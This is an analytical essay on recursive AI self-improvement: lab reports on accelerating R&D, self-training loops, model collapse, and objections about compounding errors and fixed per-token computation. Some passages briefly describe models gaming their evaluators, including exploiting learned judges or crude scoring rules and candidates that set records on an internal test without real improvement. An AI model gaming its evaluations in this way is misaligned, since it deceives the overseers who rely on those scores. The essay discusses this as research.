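METR saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's broader conclusion that it observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and notes that Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Tadepalli agrees about the coming year, but only because Anthropic can buy more compute. A year without a bottleneck could bring AI much closer to human level, but it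 is little evidence about whether an intelligence explosion could continue after chip supplies tightened.

### Google's steadier progress

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

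Seven weeks after Argon's release, the company's account sounded different. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds from the same interview that AI now helps to design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and debug new models, with people keeping oversight. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

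Both accounts may be true. The effect of AI could have grown in the weeks between them, or AI could have made releases more frequent without making capability rise faster. AI may also have become necessary just to maintain the old pace. If each advance takes more work than the last, a lab whose AI tools exactly offset the extra work will see steady progress, and its head can truthfully call those tools a major factor in that progress.

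Google's steady progress on the capability index is evidence against an explosion already under way there, but it doesn't suggest that progress is about to stop. Steady progress is enough to reach any level the index can measure.

### How strong is the loop?

The most specific sceptical estimate comes from the writer Ramez Naam, who argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone produce runaway growth. Naam concludes that better AI adds much less to research than the next advance requires, because keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources, ideas get harder to find, and real research is harder than benchmarks suggest.

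On one reading of the estimate, each improvement leads to a further improvement only a tenth to a fifth as large. An outside advance worth 1 point would then be worth between 1.11 and 1.25 points in total, counting all the improvements that follow from it. AI would usefully amplify human effort and investment, but progress would fade if those stopped growing.

This conflicts less with METR's finding than it seems to, because METR estimated how much faster research is now, while Naam estimated whether the gains are large enough to produce the next ones. A tool that doubles the pace of research once can greatly raise METR's estimate while barely changing Naam's.

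However, later evidence has weakened the claim in Naam's September essay that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. Mowshowitz objects that this impression depends on looking only at public models, whose scores fit a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. The steeper trend is much harder to dismiss when Anthropic's internal models are included. That trend is not runaway acceleration, but it suggests that a fit to public data can miss a recent change.

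Fitted curves are also unreliable for judging a margin of 5 to 10. METR's estimate of the pace varied by a factor of 2.6 depending on the analysis, even though METR had internal data on a single company. Estimating the loop's strength also requires knowing the size of past research inputs and AI's contribution to them. On the other side, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its own benchmarks than for independent ones, in which case its internal trend exaggerates the acceleration. Naam acknowledges the uncertainty, calls for better data and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

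Naam's estimate is relevant to whether AI could cause explosive growth or sustain progress alone. It doesn't count against AGI, because people and money are still entering the self-improvement loop from outside, and Naam expects AI to improve incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology. The host of the blog where the essay appeared is agnostic about the argument and expects AI to become strongly superhuman in most or all respects either way.

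### Lossy self-improvement

In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) accepts that models are becoming central to their own development but expects friction to keep the loop from exploding. He says an explosion would require models to be able to keep improving themselves, each generation to bring bigger improvements than the last, and the loop to lose no efficiency as it runs. He thinks friction undermines all three. As companies add agents and compute, more of the work is lost or repeated. Jones's equation already allows for such duplication.

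Lambert's most concrete example of friction is that agents are good at optimising one number at a time. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, for instance, agents run experiments on their own to lower a model's test loss. But a model with a lower loss isn't necessarily more useful, and the best human researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, so people could still have to do most of the difficult work even if agents automated most of the steps.

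Lambert wrote this in March, before METR's assessment, and predicted that progress would look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. The doubling at Anthropic doesn't clearly refute this, because progress can shift to a faster rate and still be linear. Linear progress on a capability index may also represent exponential growth in effective compute. If the index keeps accelerating for another year or two, the prediction will be much harder to defend.

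Lambert's requirements are also stricter than an intelligence explosion needs, because a self-improvement loop can lose efficiency in every round and still accelerate if AI labour grows fast enough to compensate. Reaching human level takes even less, since people can keep doing the parts of the research that agents can't.

*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a division between observers who think automated research will rapidly accelerate AI and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing tools. Many people who doubt an intelligence explosion still expect AI to automate human work eventually. In a November debate published as Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), for example, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median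 date of 2040 for full automation.

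## How far do models get when they train on their own output?

Models that train on their own output usually improve for a few rounds and then level off, unless something outside them shows which outputs are good. If a proof checker, a test suite or a person does this, they can get much further, though some training runs still collapse. There is a mathematical argument that self-training can't keep improving a model without limit, but it applies only if almost nothing from outside enters the training loop, and in practice developers have no reason to train models that way.

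### The basic loop

Most self-training follows the same four steps:

1. The model writes many answers to each question in a large set.
2. An evaluator scores the answers.
3. A program keeps the best ones.
4. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those, and the loop starts again.

STaR is an early version that Chen and colleagues describe as the backbone of later work. It keeps the lines of reasoning that reach a known correct answer. In the most closed version, the model scores its own answers.

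It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from text it could already write. But a model writes both good and bad answers, and if it can tell them apart better than chance, training can make the good ones more common. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, call the possible gain the generation-verification gap. In simplified notation, it is

$$\text{gap} = J(\text{answers the judge keeps}) - J(\text{all answers})$$

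where $J$ is the average true score.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, then checks its answers, accepting 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the answers it keeps are right, a gap of 22 points over its original accuracy. If training raises the model's accuracy to that of the answers it keeps, and its judging stays equally good, the odds of a right answer triple each round, and accuracy rises from 60% to 82%, 93% and 98%. If the model accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, the gap is zero however many answers it writes.

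In practice the judging doesn't stay equally good. Song and colleagues ran the loop on school maths problems with models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Larger models levelled off about as quickly as smaller ones. The models also lost variety. After self-training, they were more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many, probably because they had stopped producing rare correct answers that they couldn't recognise as correct.

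The gap also depends on the task. On factual questions it was below one percentage point for every model, since a model that never learned a fact can't recognise it either. On 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles only the largest models gained anything, even though Sudoku should be ideal for self-training because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The smaller models couldn't reliably check a grid. One of the largest models solved 9% of the puzzles, and 26% of the answers it kept after checking were right.

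### Can models correct themselves?

A model might instead reread its answer and fix the mistakes. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by asking models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. On a sample of 200 school maths questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, one review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76% to 38%. The wrong options often looked relevant, and the request for a review may have prompted the model to switch to one of them.

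GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% when the process stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key. So it could fix some of its mistakes, but without the key it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

Having copies of a model criticise one another wasn't a good substitute for the answer key. With nine responses per question, debate between copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% accuracy, while a simple majority vote reached 88.2%.

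Since then, developers have started training models to correct themselves instead of just asking them to. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes two such methods. SCoRe uses reinforcement learning over several attempts at a problem, and S²R rewards both the final result and the steps of checking and correction. A model trained with outside information can therefore later correct itself without it, so the 2023 result isn't a permanent limit of language models.

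Self-correction remains uneven, though. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did. A strong model has already avoided the easy mistakes, so those that remain are harder to fix. When Song and colleagues paired different models and held the judge fixed, the gap similarly shrank as the model writing the answers became more capable. A self-training loop may therefore need a better judge in each round to keep its gains the same size.

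### Loops with more of the work automated

In self-rewarding training, one model both writes the answers and scores them, and both abilities can improve from round to round. The risk is that the model makes the same errors when judging as when writing. Chen and colleagues report a study by Tan and others in which rewards based on a model's confidence reinforced its most confident mistakes. But some gains are possible without any outside check. In Self-Verified Distillation, a model filters its own solutions to questions that have no answer key, and its performance improves in maths, science and programming.

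In self-play, the model also sets the problems. Absolute Zero has a model invent reasoning tasks and checks the answers by running code. R-Zero has a "Challenger" write problems at the edge of what a "Solver" can do, and trains the two in turn. Researchers call these methods "zero-data" because neither uses human-written tasks. But both start from a model already trained on an enormous amount of human text, and Absolute Zero's code execution provides a check independent of the model's own judgment.

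According to Chen and colleagues, self-play works remarkably well where a program can check the results but is fragile elsewhere. One study they cite found that collapse is the normal outcome if either the filter on the training data or the link between reward and reality fails. The part of the system that writes the problems may also settle on a narrow range that reliably earns rewards, leaving the solver little new to learn.

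A reliable check doesn't guarantee steady progress either. The survey describes experiments by Lin in which a model trained on code with a genuine pass-or-fail reward first improved and then got much worse within the same run, with performance sometimes falling almost to zero. Two standard methods for stabilizing training didn't prevent this.

Other systems keep the model's weights fixed and rewrite the software around it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that edits its own code, tests each new version on programming benchmarks, and keeps an archive of versions to build on. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial, but it relies on tests instead of proofs. Zhang and colleagues point out that the system still depends on external benchmarks and on criteria that people designed.

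Agents don't always write useful material for themselves. SkillsBench (2026) tests written procedures that agents can load when needed. Procedures written by people raised success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models brought no measurable gain. Newer systems try to close this gap by testing and revising the procedures, which again adds an outside check.

The most autonomous example in the survey is A-Evolve-Training. For several weeks, it ran the whole later stage of training for a 30-billion-parameter model without human involvement. It proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched the runs, evaluated the results and selected which changes to keep. After four rounds, the model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and placed eighth out of about 4,000.

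Partway through, candidates began setting records on the system's own development test without improving on the external measure. The system detected the mismatch and began penalizing candidates for high scores on its own test. A loop can therefore sometimes repair its own evaluator, but this one needed an external score to detect the problem. People had also chosen the objective and the range of changes the system could try, and four rounds are too few to show whether the gains would have continued.

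### Why gains shrink on a capped score

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, gave a coding agent four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems. They ran each problem five times with every combination of two Claude models and three kinds of feedback, for a total of 1,650 runs. The gain from each extra round shrank towards zero.

They also prove that this must eventually happen on any score with a maximum. Let $V_t$ be the average score after round $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose that every round brings a positive gain $\eta_t = V_t - V_{t-1}$. When we add up the gains, the intermediate scores cancel:

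$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \eta_t = V_T - V_0 \le 1 - V_0$$

This holds for any number of rounds $T$, so even infinitely many gains add up to at most $1 - V_0$. The gains must therefore tend to zero, because otherwise infinitely many of them would be larger than some fixed positive amount, and their total would be infinite. For any $c > 0$, at most $(1 - V_0)/c$ rounds can bring a gain of $c$ or more. For example, an agent that starts at 0.6 can gain a percentage point or more at most 40 times. The gains don't have to shrink in every round, since a large one can follow a small one.

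The proof shows very little about ability, because it relies only on the score having a maximum. It applies equally to a student who takes the same exam every week. Shrinking gains on a capped score can look like rapid growth on another scale, as in the earlier example of reliability and steps between failures. The top score might also be well above the threshold for general intelligence, or the test might cover only a small part of general intelligence.

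Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose that a loop levels off if the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed, and can avoid this only if the set grows. They suggest that rewriting the software around a model might enlarge the set without changing the weights, though they assume the weights impose a final ceiling. Gains on a score capped at 1 will shrink even if the set grows, so evidence that a loop hasn't leveled off would have to come from a measure without a maximum. They describe an experiment that would test the idea but haven't run it.

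Their data also don't show why the coding agent levelled off. The problems left after the first round were fewer and harder. In 401 real development sessions with AI, commits (saved sets of changes) got smaller as the session went on, but they also did in 9,395 sessions from before AI coding tools. Adding more agents wouldn't necessarily help either. The 55 problems included at least one that none of the 30 agents they compared could solve, and 23 that a majority failed to solve. All 30 used models from the same family, so agents from different developers might have more varied weaknesses.

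### Zenil's argument against closed self-training

The computer scientist Hector Zenil and co-authors go further in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026). They argue that a model can't improve without limit by learning from its own output, whatever score we use. Let $P$ be the true distribution of the data, $Q_t$ the model after $t$ rounds, and $\alpha_t$ the share of the training signal that comes from outside. Each new model trains on the mixture

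$$\alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t)Q_t$$

The argument has four premises:

1. Training makes each new model match the distribution of its training data as closely as possible.
2. As the system becomes more autonomous, the outside share $\alpha_t$ falls towards zero.
3. Each round uses a finite sample, so rare things drop out and random errors build up.
4. A model that learns only from its predecessor's output can't contain more information about the world than its predecessor did.

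They conclude that the models lose variety, drift away from the truth and stop improving.

The third premise is sound. If a model produces some unusual but correct idea once in a million samples, a training set of a million samples will miss it 37% of the time. When it does, a successor that copies the set exactly will never produce the idea, and neither will any later model that learns only from that successor.

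The fourth premise follows from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem, but a system can become much more capable without new information by working out the consequences of what it already has. The product of two large primes determines both primes, and the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but finding the primes or the move may take an enormous amount of work. Training can store the results so that the system needn't work them out again.

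The first premise describes pretraining well, but it leaves out the filter in the basic loop. When an evaluator keeps only the good answers, the new model learns to match a better distribution than its predecessor produced. The premise also treats $Q = P$ as the best possible outcome. If $P$ is human writing, a perfect model would then write exactly as people do, mistakes included, but reinforcement learning doesn't limit a model to matching $P$.

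The premise about outside signal matters most, and the paper itself shows how much depends on it. If the outside share stays at a constant $\alpha$, and we ignore sampling errors, then

$$Q_t = \left(1-(1-\alpha)^t\right)P + (1-\alpha)^t Q_0$$

so the influence of the original model's errors shrinks by a fixed percentage each round. With only 10% outside data, less than a tenth of it remains after 22 rounds.

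Zenil and co-authors prove that the models approach the truth if the outside share stays above some fixed minimum, and argue that they collapse if it falls towards zero. But in the same idealised model, they can still approach the truth as the share falls towards zero, if the shares add up to infinity. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds, and the error keeps shrinking towards zero. If they are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, about 29% of it remains forever. With sampling errors, new errors build up in the first case as the correction weakens, unless the samples also grow.

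Zenil and co-authors say their result doesn't cover self-play under fixed rules or training with a proof checker, because the rules or the checker supply a signal that doesn't depend on the model. They doubt that such signals help much outside formal subjects. A learned judge can degrade in the same way as the model it supervises, and a model can exploit a crude scoring rule without getting better at the real task. This worry is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't settle it, because the worry is about the quality of the outside signal and the theorem is about training without one.

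The argument is also wrong to equate working without people with working without outside information. An AI that runs experiments, tests software or measures a chip's speed receives information from the world even if no person is involved. A-Evolve-Training ran without people but still used an external score. The theorem therefore rules out unlimited improvement by a system that only imitates itself, which isn't how AI companies are trying to improve their models.

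### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case that training models on their own output is a real danger in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. When each generation of models trains on the output of the one before, the rare parts of the original data disappear and the models eventually degenerate, which is called model collapse. This could affect even developers who never intended to train models this way, because they collect much of their data from the web, which now contains a great deal of AI-generated text.

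Most early experiments on collapse replaced the old training data with new model output in every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with keeping all the earlier data and adding the new output. They trained series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each generation got worse at predicting the original kind of story when new text replaced the old, but later generations did at least as well as the first when the old text was kept.

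They also proved why this works in a much simpler setting, where each model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. The table shows roughly how much error builds up, as a multiple of the error in the first round:

| Training data in round $i$ | Error added in round $i$ | Total after 100 rounds | Total after infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only, same amount each time | 1 | 100 | infinite |
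| Latest output only, $i$ times as much | $1/i$ | 5.2 | infinite |
| Original data plus all output so far | at most $1/i^2$ | 1.63 | 1.64 |

More synthetic data slows the collapse, but in this model only keeping the old data stops it. By round 100 the original data makes up 1% of the training set, so a small and shrinking share of real data can keep the error bounded.

The evidence has limits. The language models were tiny by current standards, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories. With one type of image model, keeping the old data greatly slowed the deterioration but didn't stop it. Even a model that avoids collapse by keeping its old data may only stay about as good as it was if nobody selects the better outputs.

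### Which signals support the most improvement

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can guide a self-improvement loop from most to least reliable:

1. **Formal verifiers**, such as proof checkers, never accept an invalid proof.
2. **Execution feedback**, from tests, compilers and benchmarks, is reliable but incomplete, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong.
3. **Learned judges**, including models that grade other models, are only as good as their own judgement, and the model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes.
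4. **Self-assessment**, such as a model's confidence or the agreement among its own answers, is the cheapest signal and the easiest to game.

They find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger higher up this ranking. Near the top are FunSearch, which found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve, which sped up some computations in Google's own AI systems. In both, a program scores every candidate. At the bottom is Mirror Loop, a study in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round made it rise again. The fall alone doesn't prove failure, since a finished answer should also stop changing, but the effect of the check suggests that many of the answers weren't finished.

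Chen and colleagues call the ranking a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Experiments in maths and programming are cheaper and more common than those in other fields, which may explain part of the ranking. Lin's runs collapsed despite a signal from the second level, so a good signal isn't enough to prevent collapse.

The most reliable signals also cover the fewest abilities. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem was worth proving. Judging research plans is harder to automate. In SoundnessBench, a test built from 1,099 research proposals scored by human reviewers, all twelve leading models were too optimistic about the proposals' soundness. A loop that relied only on formal checks and software tests could therefore produce the lopsided growth described earlier, with judgement far behind maths and programming.

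Developers are trying to extend the range by also training the judges. This could keep a loop going longer, or it could just move the errors from the model to the judge. Developers can also have people check the abilities that no program can. It is still unknown how much outside signal a loop needs to keep improving, and Chen and colleagues list this question first among the field's open problems.

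## Do compounding errors or limited computation rule out general intelligence in language models?

Compounding errors and limited computation don't rule out general intelligence in current AI systems, though both are serious problems for a language model that has to answer immediately and can't check its work. If every mistake is permanent, long answers almost always fail. But a system that repairs mistakes faster than it makes them can stay mostly correct however long it works. A language model does limited computation per token, but it can do more by writing more tokens or running a program.

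### LeCun's formula

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, argues that autoregressive language models can't approach human-level intelligence. Some of his reasons concern what a model can learn from text, and two concern how it generates text.

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, calls these models "doomed" because their errors accumulate. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of $n$ tokens is then correct with probability

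$$P = (1-e)^n$$

With $e = 0.01$, a 500-token answer is correct 0.7% of the time, and the chance of success halves every 69 tokens. If better training cut $e$ to 0.001, the chance would halve every 693 tokens, so longer answers would still fail. LeCun therefore considers the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he still called the models doomed in September 2025.

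The formula also applies to people. Anyone who makes permanent mistakes at a constant rate will fail at a long enough task. So the formula counts against general intelligence in language models only if they make such mistakes much more often than people do.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions. The formula assumes that errors are equally likely at every position, independent of one another and impossible to repair, and that every token is equally important.

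### Are errors independent and equally important?

According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Suppose errors are instead concentrated in some questions, so that a model makes none on half of all questions and gets 2% of tokens wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, so LeCun's formula predicts that it will get 0.7% of 500-token answers right, but it gets half of them right. The formula fails because a model that has made no mistakes so far is probably answering an easy question, so its next token is probably right too.

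Dependence between errors can also make it harder for a model to recover from a mistake. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how, once a model makes an error, it bases all its later tokens on flawed text. This doesn't make a flawless answer less likely, because the answer already contains an error.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that a few key tokens determine whether an answer is right, so tokens should not all be treated alike. It cites a finding that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend meaningfully on distant context. By that rough guide, a 500-token answer has 45 key tokens. If the error rate on those is 1% and errors elsewhere are harmless, the answer is right 64% of the time.

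But the gain comes entirely from the harmless errors. If the model still averaged five errors per answer but all of them fell on key tokens, the answer would be right only 0.5% of the time. If longer answers contain more key tokens, the chance of success still falls exponentially, though more slowly.

### Repairing mistakes

The assumption that errors are permanent matters most. Suppose that at each step, sound work goes wrong with probability $e$, and the system repairs flawed work with probability $r$. In the long run, errors and repairs balance, and the share of steps at which the work is sound is

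$$\frac{r}{r+e}$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.1$, this is 0.1/0.11, or about 91%. The table shows the chance that the work is sound after a given number of steps:

| Steps | No repair | Repair rate 0.001 | Repair rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 90.5% | 93.7% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 61.4% | 90.9% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 39.2% | 90.9% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 9.5% | 90.9% |

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) derives the same long-run limit as part of an argument that errors compound. It assumes that $r$ is far smaller than $e$, because in its mathematical model a wrong intermediate result leads back to the right one only by luck. That assumption is reasonable for a language model that never rereads its work, but not for one that looks for mistakes and corrects them.

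LeCun's formula remains true if it counts only tokens that take the answer outside the set of correct answers, because such errors are permanent by definition. But few mistakes then count. If a model writes that 7 × 8 is 54 and corrects itself before answering, the answer never left the set. An error rate of 1% is therefore far too high.

Checking a long answer in pieces also means the model needs far fewer tokens to get it right. Suppose errors are permanent and occur at 1% of tokens, but a verifier can recognise a correct 500-token answer. The model would need 152 complete attempts on average, or about 76,000 tokens. If the verifier can instead check every 50 tokens, and the model rewrites only the pieces that fail, the average falls to about 830 tokens. For an answer twice as long, the first method needs about 23 million tokens and the second about 1,650. A proof checker can check proofs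 step by step. Miranda proposes testing whether the repair model fits such systems better than LeCun's formula, but reports no results yet.

LeCun accepts that models can work with a separate evaluator. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that "There's no search in a pure LLM" (large language model), and that systems which generate many candidates and pick the best are no longer pure LLMs. The distinction is fair, but it limits his conclusion to pure LLMs, which AI companies mostly no longer rely on for difficult work.

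Repair has limits too. A review can introduce mistakes, as when GPT-4 changed right answers to wrong ones in the self-correction experiments described earlier. If reviews repaired flawed steps at a rate of 0.1 but spoiled sound ones at a rate of 0.05, the long-run share of sound steps would fall from 91% to about 63%. Some mistakes are also permanent, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If one error in a thousand were of this kind, the chance of having avoided all permanent errors would halve about every 76,000 steps. LeCun's formula would then apply again, but over far longer tasks. Errors that the system can't recognise are a bigger problem, since its repair rate for those is close to zero.

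### Experiments on long tasks

In 2023, Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, and found that the models did very badly on problems with many steps. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to nearly zero on larger problems. They also trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. The model became almost perfect at the sizes it had seen but failed at larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step.

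They concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data instead of applying a general procedure. On one size of problem that GPT-3 hadn't seen in training, 82% of its correct answers included at least one mistake in the working. This supports their conclusion, though it also shows that a wrong step doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. All three models predate the wide use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason, so the results are weak evidence about current systems.

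In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models carry out a plan when they don't have to make it themselves. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At every turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but without written reasoning even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

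Their models also got worse over successive turns, which LeCun's formula doesn't predict. To find out why, the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better, but were no better at handling the mistakes in them. A model that has learned to continue text plausibly may continue a record full of errors with more errors.

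This could make long tasks even harder than LeCun suggests. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model in which every past error raises the chance of the next, so the error rate grows exponentially. If the rate started at 1% and rose by a fiftieth of its value at each step, it would reach about 7% by step 100, though nobody has fitted the model to data.

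In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, the effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason through reinforcement learning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may train models toward correct results instead of plausible continuations, or that the models may work out each turn without using their earlier answers. Asking ordinary models to check their own answers helped less.

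Reasoning models could also do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 added 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that made one uncorrected error per hundred steps could add only 22 numbers at that accuracy. GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected error per ten thousand steps.

Small gains in reliability can therefore look unimpressive on short tests but make a large difference on long tasks, as in the earlier example of steps between failures. The formula LeCun uses to argue that models are doomed also implies that the length of the tasks they complete can grow exponentially even as their progress on single steps slows.

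Adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where an agent has to choose among many possible actions. But performance on longer and more varied tasks has also improved. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks METR first used to measure time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. By November, the best public model had a horizon of 27 hours. If a 27-hour task took 100,000 tokens, a 50% success rate would require fewer than one permanent error per 140,000 tokens. These systems must be making very few mistakes, repairing most of them, or both.

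### How much can a model compute in one token?

LeCun's second objection is that a language model performs a constant number of computational steps for each token it produces. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed number of layers. Within a layer, the network processes all positions at once, and each position can use only results from earlier layers. A harder question doesn't get more layers, so the network can do only a limited number of operations in sequence, each using the result of the one before, before it produces a token.

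Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a list describes thousands of swaps between them. The obvious way to find the final order is to go through the swaps one at a time. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) explains that a transformer that answers without writing intermediate steps can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth can solve. If a widely believed conjecture is true, no such transformer can solve the cup problem for lists of every length. The same limit applies to working out everything that follows from a long set of if-then rules.

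These theorems concern problems that grow without limit, so a fixed model may still handle every problem of practical size. In the cup problem, it could combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. If each round took three layers, 99 layers would be enough for about 8.6 billion swaps. No such shortcut is known for the if-then rules, which may have to be worked through one step at a time.

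In practice, the limits are much tighter than the theorems require. Without written reasoning, even the largest ordinary models that Sinha and colleagues tested couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers in one turn. Addition is easy to do in parallel, so fixed depth can't fully explain this limit.

### Writing out the steps

A model that writes intermediate results can get past the limit, because each new token sends the text through all the layers again. In the cup problem, it can write down the new order after every swap, so it only ever has to work out one swap at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal determined how much a transformer gains from different amounts of writing:

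| Intermediate tokens, for an input of length $n$ | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| About $\log n$ | at most slightly more, with no known example |
| About $n$ | anything a machine with a fixed, finite memory can compute, including the cup problem |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time |

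*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that transformers with no limit on intermediate tokens can simulate any Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In the proof, the transformer produces one token for each step the machine takes. The token records what the machine writes, which state it enters and which way it moves along the tape. To read the current square, the transformer looks back to the token from the machine's last visit there.

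These proofs use idealised transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal slightly modify the standard design and let numerical precision grow slowly with the length of the text. But *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a result by Li and others that written steps also help with inherently serial problems when precision is fixed. The idealised transformers also never make mistakes, whereas real models can. The two objections are therefore connected, because writing more steps overcomes the limit on computation but creates more opportunities for error.

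Long calculations also take many tokens and a lot of time. If each step takes one token, a method that takes $n^2$ steps on an input of 10,000 tokens needs 100 million tokens, which would take over 11 days at 100 tokens a second. A model with tools can instead write a short program and run it on an ordinary computer, which can do the same number of simple steps in about a second. For such systems, the remaining objection is mainly that they need too much computation and time on problems they can't turn into a program.

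### Being able to compute something and learning to do it

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) partly addresses this. It proves that for anything a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a set of worked examples from which even a very simple model can learn to approximate the calculation. In this model, the score for each possible next token is a linear function of the text so far. The worked examples break a difficult calculation into easy predictions. In an experiment, a simple network without the transformer's ability to look back at chosen tokens learned to multiply four-digit numbers from examples that showed the steps.

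However, the training data must contain the steps. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) treats learning from visible steps and learning from answers alone as separate problems. It finds that when a model applies the same rule at every step, the number of examples needn't grow with the number of steps. But there are no worked examples for a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

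Reinforcement learning can help when worked examples exist but are rare. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues trained small transformers to tell whether a string of 50 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. A quarter of the examples showed a running result after each bit, and the rest gave only the final answer. After about ten million examples, a model that always chose the most probable next token still did no better than chance, because it guessed the final answer without writing out the running results. Reinforcement learning then quickly raised accuracy to 100%.

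A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model initially writes out the steps a quarter of the time and is then always right. The rest of the time it guesses, and is right half the time. If training keeps only the correct answers, 40% of the answers it keeps have the steps written out. If the model then writes out the steps 40% of the time, that share rises to 57% in the next round and 73% in the one after. The model already had a method that worked, and reinforcement learning made it use that method more often.

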